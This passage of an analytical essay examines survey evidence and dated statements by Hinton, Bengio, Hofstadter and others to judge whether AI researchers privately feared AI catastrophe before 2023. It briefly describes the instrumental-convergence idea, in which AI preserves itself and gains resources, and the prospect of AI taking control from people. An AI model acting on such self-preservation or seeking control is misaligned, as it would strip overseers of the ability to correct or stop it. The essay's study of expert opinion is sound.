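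This is what we would expect if the danger had come to seem more urgent to people who already believed in it. A large rise in the number of believers would explain it less well. But the new forecast dates were collected after the public warnings, and some respondents may have changed their forecasts because Geoffrey Hinton had changed his. Private opinion could also have stayed steady if speaking had become safer or reporters had begun to listen, so we can't tell from the surveys which of the three explanations is right.

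Some evidence from before 2023 suggests that researchers thought the problem important but not pressing. Respondents to the 2022 survey read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable machine may do exactly what people ask for rather than what they want. About 58 per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But only 27 per cent thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, and 40 per cent thought it less valuable. Researchers who held both views had no particular reason to go to the press.

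Private concern had nevertheless been growing for years in some respects. Support for giving AI safety research more priority rose by 20 percentage points between 2016 and 2022, then by only one point during the year of the public warnings. The organisers defined safety research broadly enough to include making algorithms easier to understand, so this is not a measure of fear. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), published two weeks before the pause letter, provides a better one. The share of respondents who thought an extremely bad outcome at least as likely as not trebled from 3 per cent in 2016 to 9 per cent in 2022. That is a small minority, but in a large field it could still be several times the number of people who signed the extinction-risk statement.

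### Did researchers misjudge each other?

The AI Impacts surveys show that many researchers were privately worried, but not whether they knew that others were worried too. Finding that out requires asking researchers what they think their colleagues believe, which one team did in May and June 2022.

For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2023), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They counted only those who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Of the 6,323 people who qualified, 327 (about 5 per cent) replied. Respondents agreed or disagreed, strongly or weakly, with a series of contentious statements. They had no neutral option but could decline to take a side. They then predicted what share of all qualifying researchers would agree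 with each statement, choosing from five ranges (0–20 per cent, 20–40 per cent and so on). The team used the midpoint of each range to calculate the average prediction.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
| Understanding AGI and its risks and benefits should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
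| Automation by AI could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| Scaling up existing methods will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |

More than a third of these researchers thought an AI catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war was plausible, and on average they guessed almost exactly how many of their colleagues would agree. This counts against pluralistic ignorance. At least in this part of the field, people did not think that only a handful of their colleagues were worried, although Dan Hendrycks suggested a year later that AI researchers did.

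The match is a little less impressive than it looks. As Michael and colleagues point out, people who are unsure tend to guess near the middle. If respondents believed that 30 per cent of their colleagues would agree, but each moved their guess a third of the way towards 50, the average prediction would have been about 37 per cent. An accurate average can also hide many bad guesses. On government regulation of NLP, the average prediction was fairly close to the actual figure, yet 31 per cent of respondents thought that fewer than a fifth of their colleagues would be in favour. Some of the people who worried about catastrophe may likewise have felt almost alone. Seeing their predictions separately from everyone else's would help to show whether they did.

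The respondents may also have been unusually well informed about one another's views. More than three-quarters of them followed NLP discussions on Twitter, and 37 per cent had heard of the survey there. Researchers who never looked at Twitter might have known much less about what their colleagues thought.

Seventy-three per cent of respondents expected AI to bring a social revolution, but respondents had predicted that only 57 per cent would. This 16-point gap is probably due more to cautious guessing than to researchers hiding how powerful they thought AI would become. Respondents underestimated support for every statement that more than two-thirds of them agreed with, by between 7 and 29 points. Those statements included harmless ones, such as that the field should learn more from neighbouring sciences.

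Even researchers who knew exactly how many of their colleagues shared their worry could still have feared the consequences of voicing it. A researcher may know that a third of her colleagues share her worry, without having heard any of them say so in public, but she also knows that two-thirds do not. If a hiring committee of three were drawn at random from these respondents, there would be about a 70 per cent chance that most of its members rejected the idea of a plausible AI catastrophe, so a young researcher who judged her field accurately could sensibly have decided to say nothing.

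Respondents could read "plausible" as anything from "not impossible" to "likely". In the longer version that Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) published first, 23 per cent of respondents agreed both that an AI catastrophe was plausible and that the future effects of NLP research would be good. That is nearly two-thirds of those who found a catastrophe plausible, so many of them evidently had no great wish to sound an alarm.

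On the other hand, several respondents objected that nuclear war was too extreme a comparison and said they would have agreed to something milder. Some called it ridiculous that anyone would let an AI launch nuclear weapons, while others thought that a mistaken signal from a minor AI system might cause a catastrophe in a tense enough crisis. Women (46 per cent) and people who considered themselves part of an under-represented minority (53 per cent) agreed more often than the rest. Michael and colleagues suggest that these groups may have been thinking of the harm that technology already does to people like them. So the 36 per cent were not all worried about a machine that escapes human control.

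Both sets of results were public before the pause letter, including the finding that 48 per cent of machine-learning authors gave at least a one-in-ten chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. No wave of warnings followed, perhaps because too few people read the figures or because a percentage without names was not enough to create common knowledge.

### Did the questions produce the worry?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey because he objected to its framing. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. They note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, and argue that asking scientists for the probability of extinction treats them as oracles and conceals how uncertain they are. A survey that asks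 for this probability will also get numbers from people who had never considered the question.

The organisers' results show how much wording matters. In 2023, they asked half the respondents when machines would have an even chance of outdoing people at every task, and asked the other half how likely this was by certain years. The first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years, and the second group's implied 34. When the organisers asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the expected date moved from 2047 to 2116, though the two events are nearly the same.

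The answers on extinction were also inconsistent. The median answer was 5 per cent for AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment, but 10 per cent for this happening because humans could not control AI. The second is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, and after the 2022 survey AI Impacts thought the difference might be due to chance. It appeared again in 2023 with far more respondents, so chance is no longer a good explanation. The more specific question probably made the danger easier to picture.

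*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers that included a similar question with different wording. According to AI Impacts, the median answer was lower, at 2 per cent.

Quoting 5 per cent as a measurement would therefore be a mistake. The framing objection is much weaker against comparisons over time, because the main question had the same wording in 2022 and 2023. If the questionnaire exaggerated people's worry, it presumably did so by about the same amount both times.

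### Who didn't reply?

About five in six of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2022 and 2023 never answered. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the surveys overstated how worried the field was.

If worried researchers were three times as likely as others to reply, their share of the replies could be more than double their true share. Suppose that 182 of 1,000 researchers think there is at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, and that 33 per cent of them reply, compared with 11 per cent of the other 818. The organisers would receive about 60 replies from worried researchers and 90 from the rest. The overall response rate would be 15 per cent, as in 2023, and worried researchers would make up 40 per cent of the replies, although they are only 18 per cent of the whole group.

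In general, if worried people are k times as likely to reply as others, and a share q of the replies come from worried people, then

true share = q / (q + k(1 − q))

If 40 per cent of respondents reported being worried, but worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as others, the true share would be about 18 per cent. If worried researchers were instead only half as likely to reply, perhaps because they found the subject upsetting, the true share would be about 57 per cent.

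A threefold difference seems unlikely, because the organisers tried to prevent it. Their invitations did not mention AI risk. AI Impacts' *AI hopes and fears in numbers* says that the 2016 invitation referred to "progress in the field" and offered money, so people learned of the questions about extinction only after they had started the survey. In 2023, everyone could claim $50 or an equivalent gift to charity. People who knew of AI Impacts might still have guessed the subject, and at least one sceptic, Dietterich, deliberately refused to take part.

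Respondents could also quit partway through the survey. In 2022, 738 people answered at least part of it, and 559 of them answered the question about outcomes. Of those 559, 48 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. If the other 179 had all answered and given a lower chance, the share would still have been 36 per cent.

Suppose, as a worst case, that worried researchers were three times as likely as others to reply in 2022. The reported 48 per cent would then fall to about 24 per cent. The organisers had contacted a random half of the recent authors at the two conferences, about 4,271 people, so the whole group numbered about 8,500. Even after this harsh correction, about 2,000 of them would have privately put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at one in ten or more before the wave of public warnings began. That is many more than the roughly 160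 professors of AI and dozens of company researchers who signed the extinction-risk statement.

### How much thought lay behind the answers?

A respondent could give a disastrous outcome some probability without being seriously worried about it. Respondents in 2016 were told to expect the questionnaire to take 12 minutes, and it covered much more than extinction. Someone dividing 100 per cent among five outcomes might give the worst one 5 per cent only because zero would seem overconfident. In 2023, 64 per cent of respondents gave some probability to both the best outcome and the worst.

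Such numbers can be casual guesses. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which researchers asked college graduates for the probability of an AI catastrophe in two ways. The answers differed by a factor of nearly a million, and were far lower when the graduates first saw the odds of some very unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to probabilities, but many of them may never have tried to distinguish a 1 in 20 chance from a 1 in 2,000 chance.

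People who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates of that risk in the 2023 survey. Severin Field examined this pattern more closely in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts. About 63 per cent of the experts had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is the idea that it would be useful for AI systems with very different goals to preserve themselves and gain resources. Most arguments that AI could escape control depend on it.

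Experts who were less familiar with instrumental convergence tended to be less worried, but the connection was weak. Familiarity accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in whether they thought people overstate catastrophic risks (a correlation of −0.23). Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied. Some of those who did were safety researchers from the fellowship that supported his work, who would naturally be familiar with the arguments and worried.

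Field also tested whether reading could change respondents' minds. Each read a short passage, either a warning about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed, and no passage had a statistically significant effect. This was a weak test, because the reading took only five minutes and only 87 people got that far. But the AI Impacts results are similar. In October 2023, after six months of headlines about extinction, researchers' median answer was still 5 per cent. So worry probably leads people to the arguments more often than the arguments lead people to worry.

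In Field's survey, 77 per cent of experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, although the two are in some tension. A journalist who interviewed one of these respondents could have reported either opinion without the other.

### Five per cent and three per cent

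In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London emailed almost 100,000 people who had recently published AI papers. They analysed 4,260 replies, a response rate of 7.6 per cent by their calculation. They did not ask for probabilities. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", with a blank space for the answer. The researchers sorted the 3,718 answers into about 50 categories. The largest were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) and lost jobs (7.1 per cent). Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk.

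That number depends on which categories are included. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0 per cent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 per cent) separately. Adding both would bring the total to at most 8.4 per cent of respondents, since one answer could fall into as many as three categories. The sample was also broader than AI Impacts', since it included social scientists who study AI and scientists who only use it.

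Even 8 per cent is far below the 38 per cent who had given at least a one-in-ten chance to an extremely bad outcome the previous autumn. But the earlier survey asked for a probability, while this one asked what worried researchers most. Consider a researcher who believes that machines better than people at everything will arrive around 2050, and that there would then be a 5 per cent chance of disaster. She could honestly give that probability and still name misinformation as her greatest worry, because it is already happening and she is sure about it. If the whole field thought as she does, the median estimate would be 5 per cent and almost nobody would name extinction as their greatest worry.

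In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 86 per cent of those asked thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists, by Bao and others, in which the largest group, 41 per cent, saw both high risks and high benefits in AI.

Still, the small number who named extinction is a reason to doubt how seriously people meant the 5 per cent. A 5 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths. Anyone who took that figure literally and expected the machines within their lifetime would struggle to rank extinction below faked videos. Most respondents must therefore have thought the danger was distant, judged it by something other than expected deaths, or written down a number they did not quite believe.

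Before 2023, a large part of the field would admit in private that AI might end in catastrophe, but few said so publicly. If most of them ranked this danger well below other worries, though, many had no urgent warning to withhold. Those who did were probably a much smaller group, closer to the 9 per cent who in 2022 put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 50 per cent or more.

In October 2023, AI Impacts asked some of the researchers it surveyed how far people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstanding AI research. Even after public warnings about those risks, about 55 per cent answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely", so a researcher who voiced concerns that autumn could still expect many colleagues to think she was mistaken.

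## Had the researchers who spoke in 2023 held their views for years?

Anonymous surveys show that some AI researchers were worried before 2023, but they don't show whether Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio was among them. For the best-known speakers, we have to look at what they said and wrote at the time.

### What counts as evidence

People tend to remember their past opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. Anyone who claims to have worried in private for years therefore needs a record from before 2023 to support the claim, such as an email, a recording or a remark that a witness published.

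Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built*, reports an example Hinton gave of how memory goes wrong. John Dean, a lawyer in Richard Nixon's White House, described conversations about Watergate before he knew that tapes of them existed. He muddled the details and mixed up who had said what, but "the gist of it was all right". Hinton was defending chatbots that make things up, not discussing his own past. Still, a researcher may likewise be right that she had doubts about AI but wrong by five years about when they began, which matters here because the question is how long she had held them.

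Feelings about the past can also change quickly. In May 2023 Hinton told the New York Times that a part of him regretted his life's work. By November, according to Rothman, he did not regret it and had recently sent a journalist a link to Edith Piaf's "Non, je ne regrette rien". Both answers may have been honest, but a reader of only one interview would get the wrong idea.

Both Hinton and Bengio said that they had only just changed their minds. Hindsight should lead people to say that they were worried earlier than they really were, so these accounts are easier to believe, although a recent change of mind is also a convenient excuse for earlier silence.

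### Four positions

| Position before 2023 | Prominent examples | Dated record |
|---|---|---|
| Worried, and saying so in public | Stuart Russell, Shane Legg | Russell's public warnings from 2013 onwards; Legg's 2008 thesis |
| Worried, mostly in private | Douglas Hofstadter, in part | A 2014 talk to Google engineers, which a witness described in 2019 |
| Aware of the argument, but expecting any danger to be far off | Hinton, Bengio | Hinton's remarks to a journalist in 2015; Bengio's emails to his research group at about that time |
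| Not yet convinced that machines could soon overtake people | Hinton, Bengio, Hofstadter | Their own statements in the spring and summer of 2023 |

Three names appear twice because a person can hold an old belief about one question and a new belief about another.

Russell and Legg had clearly held their views for years. Russell thought the problem was worth working on long before ChatGPT. *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (The New Yorker, 2015) reports that he was already telling other AI researchers a cautionary tale from nuclear physics. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark the next day, went for a walk, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell accepted that human-level AI would need more breakthroughs, but said that those "can happen overnight".

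Most researchers had at least heard the argument. New Statesman (2023) quotes Alan Turing's prediction from 1951 that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". The usual response was that it was much too early to worry. In 2015 Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told The New Yorker that AI was "eons away". Oren Etzioni said he had looked into such questions decades before and had found the problem too remote to think about productively. He thought much of the disagreement arose because people had different time scales in mind.

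### Hinton in 2015 and 2023

Hinton gave the main talk at a conference of AI researchers at the Royal Society in London in 2015. Afterwards the journalist Raffi Khatchadourian found him talking to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. Hinton said he expected researchers to achieve AI "no sooner than 2070". He added that he was "in the camp that is hopeless".

Hinton may have been echoing Bostrom, who had complained earlier that day that people thought the problem of controlling AI was either hopeless or so easy that it would solve itself. But when Bostrom asked whether Hinton meant that AI would not be a cause for good, Hinton answered that political systems would use it "to terrorize people". Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

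Khatchadourian then asked whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control its parents. A baby can control its mother, he said, because biology has wired her to respond, but less intelligent things do not have "a good track record" of controlling more intelligent ones.

Hinton already worked for Google when he said all this to a reporter from a famous magazine, so he was not hiding his view that machines cleverer than people would be hard to control. But he did not sound alarmed about it, perhaps because he was unlikely to live until 2070.

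| Question | Hinton in 2015 | Hinton in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Could people control machines more intelligent than themselves? | Probably not, judging by the track record | Nobody knows how to stop them from wanting control |
| When will machines match people? | Not before 2070 | They are very close |
| What might go wrong? | Governments use AI to terrorise people | Governments and other bad actors misuse AI, or AI itself takes over |

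Hinton's answer to the second question changed the most. He told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, and Fortune (2023) repeated the remarks in early May. On the day the New York Times announced his departure from Google, he said he had been unable to sleep for months, according to The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*. Later that year, he called himself "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks" on a podcast from The New Yorker. All these remarks place the change in late 2022 or early 2023, so he had little time to misremember it. If he hid this new fear while at Google, he did so for months rather than years.

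Hinton's explanation came partly from his own research. During his last years at Google, he worked on computer chips that would store what they learned in their physical structure, as a brain does. Such a machine might run on 30 watts instead of a megawatt. But nobody could copy its knowledge into another machine, so each machine would have to learn from scratch, and its knowledge would be lost when someone took it apart.

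Ordinary digital models use far more power, but anyone who has the file can make exact copies. Ten thousand copies can each learn something different and then share it all. People have to share what they know by talking. Bengio, who found this argument persuasive, puts the speed of speech at 39 bits per second. At that rate, an hour of talk conveys about 140,000 bits, which a fast office network can carry in less than a thousandth of a second. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that, at a conference that same week, Hinton estimated that models like GPT-4 know a thousand times as much as any one person, though they have far fewer connections than a brain. He concluded that digital intelligence might be the better kind.

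Computers could already copy files in 2015, so part of this argument was available to him then, but he didn't yet have a model good enough for the copying to matter. Rothman describes one of the exchanges with ChatGPT that impressed him. He had thought of answering an interview request with "Fox News is an oxy moron", and asked ChatGPT to explain the joke. It said he was calling Fox News fake news. When he pointed out the space before "moron", it added that he was comparing the channel to the addictive drug OxyContin.

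Hinton remembered his earlier forecast accurately. In 2023 he said he used to think such machines were 30 to 50 years away or more, and in 2015 he had put them at least 55 years away. But he may have exaggerated how much his other views had changed. He told the New Statesman that for a long time he had believed machines could not surpass biological intelligence, yet in 2015 he had talked readily about people trying to control things cleverer than themselves. He may have been answering a hypothetical question in 2015, or he may later have meant only that existing methods could not surpass the brain.

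In *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, the journalist Robert Wright (2026) remembers Hinton as an "ebullient advocate" of neural networks and judges that Hinton took decades to feel the full force of their implications. That fits the later record, but an interview about a new technique might not have brought out any fears he had at the time.

### Why a new date can produce a new fear

A researcher's estimate of the chance of disaster within 20 years is roughly the chance that machines overtake people in that time, multiplied by the chance that it goes badly if they do. If she puts the first at 2 per cent and the second at 50 per cent, her estimate is 1 per cent. If she raises the first to 50 per cent after seeing a new model, her estimate rises to 25 per cent, although she has not changed her mind about whether people could control such machines.

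Yann LeCun's case shows that a researcher can revise his estimate of when AI will reach human levels of ability without becoming worried about it. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told the US Senate in July that he, Hinton and LeCun had all revised their estimates. But LeCun told Rothman that year, "I'm not scared of A.I." He thought it would be "relatively easy" to give machines goals that matched people's, and that the desire to dominate had nothing to do with intelligence. He saw almost no danger in such AI, so changing the date made little difference to his level of concern. The evidence that LeCun changed his estimate is weaker because it comes from Bengio rather than from LeCun himself.

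Hinton had said in 2015 that AI would be difficult to control. His fear in 2023 seems to have combined that old belief with a new one, that the difficulty would arrive soon.

He also told Rothman that he didn't sign the pause letter because China would not stop developing AI for six months, which had nothing to do with hiding a worry. He said this later, but by then he had left Google and had been warning about extinction for half a year, so he had little reason to make it up.

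### Bengio's two changes of mind

Bengio signed the pause letter in March 2023. In Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, he wrote, "I probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago", and said that AI had accelerated unexpectedly and that his opinion had changed. He did not claim to have seen the danger coming, although that could have made him look wiser. Matuschak (2023), in *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*, dates Bengio's statement to 5 April, two weeks after the letter.

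Bengio writes in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he had been interested in the topic "for about a decade", but in his emails from about 2015 he was mostly arguing against David Krueger's fears. His long interest therefore doesn't show that he had been worried for ten years.

Those emails are also evidence that he wasn't hiding a worry, because he told his research group much the same as he told the radio audience. He might have been less candid with a whole laboratory than with a close friend, but if he had been secretly frightened, he would have had little reason to argue the opposite at such length to his students.

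He was generally willing to talk about harm from AI, but he set aside the possibility of losing control over superhuman machines. In 2017 and 2018 he helped start the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for developing AI responsibly, and he later led an international working group on the subject. He also supported rules against discrimination by AI systems and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

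His August 2023 essay explains how he came back to it. When ChatGPT appeared, he first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed that it used language so well and often seemed to reason. GPT-4 was better still, apparently just because OpenAI had used more computing power and more or better data. This mattered to him because his own papers had argued that deliberate reasoning would require a missing ingredient. He had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, but now put it at 5 to 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence.

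TIME, which interviewed him in the same month, describes his response to first encountering ChatGPT as "visceral". This is hard to reconcile with the other account, in which he calmly looked for errors, though both date from only nine months after the event. He may have reacted in both ways, or the magazine may have condensed a winter of growing unease into one moment.

### Looking away

Bengio read a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible* in 2019 but avoided thinking its argument through. This is best described as motivated avoidance, which means not following an argument to its conclusion because the conclusion would be painful or against one's interests. A person who does this already knows enough to reach the conclusion but doesn't try. She differs from someone who has reached it and hides it from others, and from someone who would reach it if she had more evidence.

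Bengio changed his forecast in 2023 because of new evidence. He could not have known in 2019 that simply training larger models would bring so much progress. But he also concluded in 2023 that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. By his own account, he reached that conclusion after he "started reading more about AI safety". The book he evaluated in 2019 was about this problem, so he could have read more about it then.

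He had reasons for not doing so. If human-level AI was centuries away, it would probably work quite differently from current systems, so nobody could yet design safety mechanisms for it. People would also benefit greatly from AI long before any such danger arose. These are respectable arguments that many of his colleagues accepted, and someone who believed them might sensibly have worked on something else.

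However, Bengio did not treat human-level AI as too remote to work on. He had spent almost a decade trying to give neural networks the ability to reason deliberately, which he considered one of the main things separating them from people. So the goal seemed close enough to pursue, even though the danger of reaching it seemed too distant to think about much. That difference is the best evidence that he was avoiding the argument, and it does not depend on his memory of how he felt. It is not proof, because scientists often work towards goals they do not expect to live to see.

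Hinton, by contrast, seems to have acknowledged by 2015 at least some of the harm AI could do. That year he told Bostrom that he expected governments to abuse the technology, and that he was building it anyway because discovery was so enjoyable.

### Hofstadter's collapsing beliefs

Douglas Hofstadter is a useful comparison because he had no AI company to protect. In 2023 he was a professor at Indiana University in his late seventies, and had won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about how minds could arise from matter. If fear for his career had ever kept him quiet, it should have stopped doing so long before then.

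In *Doug Hofstadter*, a podcast episode from June 2023, Kim asked Hofstadter about recent progress in AI. He said he used to think it would take hundreds of years to produce "anything even remotely like a human mind". He had accepted that computers could in principle rival people, but the goal seemed so distant that he wasn't worried. By the time of the interview, he thought machines might eclipse humanity in five years, or perhaps 20. He called the collapse of his core beliefs "a very traumatic experience" and said he thought about it practically every day.

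Hofstadter's fear of AI was on record before 2023. In 2014 some of Google's AI staff invited him to speak, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, his former doctoral student, went with him. She told Carroll, in *Melanie Mitchell on Artificial Intelligence and the Challenge of Common Sense*, that Hofstadter stood up and said how terrified he was of AI and how much he hated it, while the engineers sat with their "mouths agape". Mitchell described the meeting in 2019, so ChatGPT can't have influenced her account or Hofstadter's remarks.

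She had known him for decades but was still surprised by the strength of his terror, which suggests that even close colleagues can miss each other's private fears. She explained that he was less afraid of machines taking over than of the human qualities he most admired proving too easy to automate. A fairly simple program had imitated Chopin well enough to fool an audience of composers and music theorists, and he was horrified that shallow tricks might be enough to capture a human soul. He was also disturbed by the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that machines would soon leave people far behind, though he strongly doubted it.

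In 2023 Hofstadter lost that doubt and came to expect the success of AI, which he had dreaded for a long time. He told Kim that systems from "maybe 20 years ago" had first given him pause, and an essay he published about the Chopin program in 2002 supports his account.

Hofstadter was still critical of the technology in public. That July he argued that people who treated chatbots as reliable authorities would undermine "the very nature of truth", according to The Decoder's *"Gödel, Escher, Bach" author Douglas Hofstadter fears AI* (2023). He had also told Kim that the models still talked nonsense, and gave the example of a supposed proof that 3n + 1 is always odd. Thinking the models unreliable was compatible with being frightened by how quickly they were improving.

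### Has anyone admitted to hiding a worry?

It is hard to find a prominent researcher who says plainly that they feared for years that AI might cause human extinction and hid it. Hinton comes closest in one respect, because he admitted that he had held back criticism until he left Google. But he meant criticism of companies, and he dated his new fear to the preceding months. Hofstadter expressed his dread to a room of about 20 Google engineers and let Mitchell publish it, so he does not seem to have been hiding it.

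The other evidence is second-hand. Russell in 2015 and Dan Hendrycks in 2023 spoke of colleagues who worried in private, but neither named anyone who then confirmed having had such worries.

Embarrassment may explain part of this silence. But once Hinton and Bengio had made the worry respectable, researchers who claimed to have shared it all along would have looked far-sighted, and Timur Kuran expects many people to make such claims after a revolution. Few of the most famous speakers made one, which is modest evidence that few of them had hidden the worry for years.

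### Five people and several thousand

Five famous researchers are too few to show much about everyone else who spoke in 2023. Even if 30 per cent of the speakers had been hiding a serious worry for years, there would be about a 17 per cent chance (0.7⁵) that a random sample of five included none of them.

These five are not a random sample either. Journalists were asking Hinton for his opinion in 2015 because he was already eminent, which also meant he could answer frankly with less risk. They were not asking new research scientists. The people with the most reason to conceal a worry were mostly junior, and they have left the fewest public records of what they thought.

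Someone could learn more by asking 50 randomly chosen AI scientists who signed the extinction-risk statement for emails, lecture slides or draft papers from before 2023 that mention the danger. If a fifth of all these signatories had private records of an old worry and were willing to share them, about ten of the 50 should produce one, give or take five or six. The count would still miss people who had worried without writing it down, and those who, like Bengio, had read the argument and managed not to think about it.
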